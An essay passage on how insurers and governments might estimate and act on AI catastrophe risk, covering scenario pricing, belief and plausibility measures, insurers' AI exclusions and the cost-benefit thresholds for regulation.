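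To assess terrorism risk, a US federal programme asks insurers to estimate what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario gives the date, time and wind direction, so each insurer can work out which of its policies would have to pay. But the insurers estimate only the loss. Underwriters pricing an AI catastrophe would also have to estimate its probability, without past claims to guide them.

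Suppose the underwriters price three scenarios:

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 200 | $4 billion | $20 million |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $50 million |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million |

If the scenarios don't overlap, the expected loss is $170 million a year. More than half of it comes from scenario C, whose probability is likely the hardest to estimate. The total also leaves out any catastrophe that isn't among the scenarios.

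Carpenter and colleagues want the two teams to work independently. Added detail can make a story seem more likely even though it can only make it less probable, so an underwriter who had also written the story might overestimate its probability. They also think that setting out the whole chain of events can reduce excessive fear by showing how much would have to go wrong. The list of scenarios and their costs is therefore probably the method's most reliable product, and a government can use it to plan its response even if it rejects the probabilities.

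### Belief and plausibility

To calculate Lohn's measures of belief and plausibility, an expert divides a total of 1 among three quantities: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, the strength of the evidence for the catastrophe, and plausibility is 1 − *N*, what remains after subtracting the evidence against it.

Lohn's six-sided die has one star and two blanks showing and three faces hidden, so [*C*, *N*, *I*] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in a star is therefore 1/6, plausibility is 1 − 2/6 = 4/6, and probability is 1/3.

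The probability here is *C*/(*C* + *N*), which ignores the hidden faces. Very different states of knowledge can therefore give the same number. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], in which case belief, probability and plausibility are all 0.25. The expert might also mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The probability is again

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) = 0.25,

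but belief is only 0.001 and plausibility is 0.997. The first expert claims to have all the relevant evidence, and the second has almost none. A government has much more reason to pay for research after hearing the second answer.

These measures are harder to use for any other decision. If a government would restrict a technology only when the chance of disaster exceeded one in 100, it would not act if it relied on a belief of 0.001, but would if it relied on a plausibility of 0.997. The three quantities are also judgements, and no event could show that an expert should have claimed 90 percent ignorance instead of 99.6 percent.

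Combining experts who disagree creates another problem. Lohn imagines a witness who is 80 percent reliable accusing one suspect of a murder, and another who is 75 percent reliable accusing a different suspect. There is a 60 percent chance that both are reliable, which is impossible if there was only one murderer. Dempster's rule, the standard method for combining such evidence, discards that 60 percent and rescales the rest. Belief in the first suspect's guilt becomes

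(0.8 × 0.25) / 0.4 = 50 percent,

and belief in the second's becomes 37.5 percent, leaving 12.5 percent for ignorance. The final figures no longer show how badly the witnesses conflicted, though in a dispute about AI risk that may be what a policymaker most needs to know.

### What insurers will cover

If Knight was right that insurance depends on a frequency someone can justify, insurers should be reluctant to cover AI, and some are. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

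Other insurers have limited their cover instead. According to the same report, QBE offered to cover fines under the EU's AI Act, but only up to 2.5 percent of a policy's total limit, or $250,000 on a $10 million policy. Chubb agreed to cover some AI risks but excluded incidents that would affect many customers at once.

An insurer might cover single failures but refuse widespread ones because correlated claims can produce a much larger loss in one year. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies that each pay up to $1 million, and each customer has a 1 percent chance of a full claim each year. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $25 million. If all the customers use the same AI model and fail together, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $1 billion.

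Insurers also offer dedicated policies for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched one, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, that pays for certain losses if an AI tool performs much worse than it did at first. For example, a chatbot's accuracy might fall from 95 percent when the policy began to 85 percent. This fits Knight's account well, because the insurer can test the tool before setting a premium and again after a claim.

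Insurers sometimes cover risks they can't measure well. They cover terrorism, with the American government sharing the largest losses, although nobody can reliably predict how often terrorists will attack. Insurers can cap their losses on a policy and limit it to one year, after which they can raise the price or withdraw. Insurance for an AI product therefore doesn't show that anyone has a defensible estimate of its risk. An exclusion is also weak evidence that the product is dangerous, because the insurer may only be worried about many claims arriving at once.

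### When governments act anyway

A government can't exclude a catastrophe from its responsibilities the way an insurer can from a policy. Carpenter and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that regulators have to allow for Knight's kind of uncertainty because it will not go away. One option is the maximin rule, under which regulators ignore probabilities and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of releasing a model is a pandemic and the worst result of delaying it is a year of lost profits, regulators following the rule would choose delay.

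Sunstein finds the rule tempting but warns that avoiding the worst case can be very costly, give up large benefits or create new dangers. The delayed model might have helped develop a vaccine against a natural pandemic. Mass deaths could then follow with or without the delay, so the rule would no longer give a clear answer. The rule works best when a precaution is cheap and could not itself lead to disaster.

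Regulators can allow for cost by calculating how likely a disaster would have to be for a rule to be worthwhile. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. If *p* is the yearly chance without the rule, the benefits exceed the cost when

0.5 × *p* × $10 trillion > $1 billion,

or when *p* is above one in 5,000. The government doesn't need to know *p*, only whether it is higher than that. For a rule with the same effect that cost $500 billion a year, *p* would have to be above one in ten.

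This calculation still depends on how well the rule works. If the $1 billion rule reduced the chance of disaster by only 1 percent of its value, *p* would have to exceed one in 100. An estimate of the rule's effect may be as hard to defend as an estimate of the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, that governments owe people reasons they can examine before restricting what those people build, therefore applies most strongly to burdensome rules. A government can point to past incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, to justify making developers report serious ones. To justify a ban on training more capable models, it would have to persuade people who would lose a great deal, and they could ask why it had relied on the concerned group's 20 percent instead of the sceptics' 0.12 percent.
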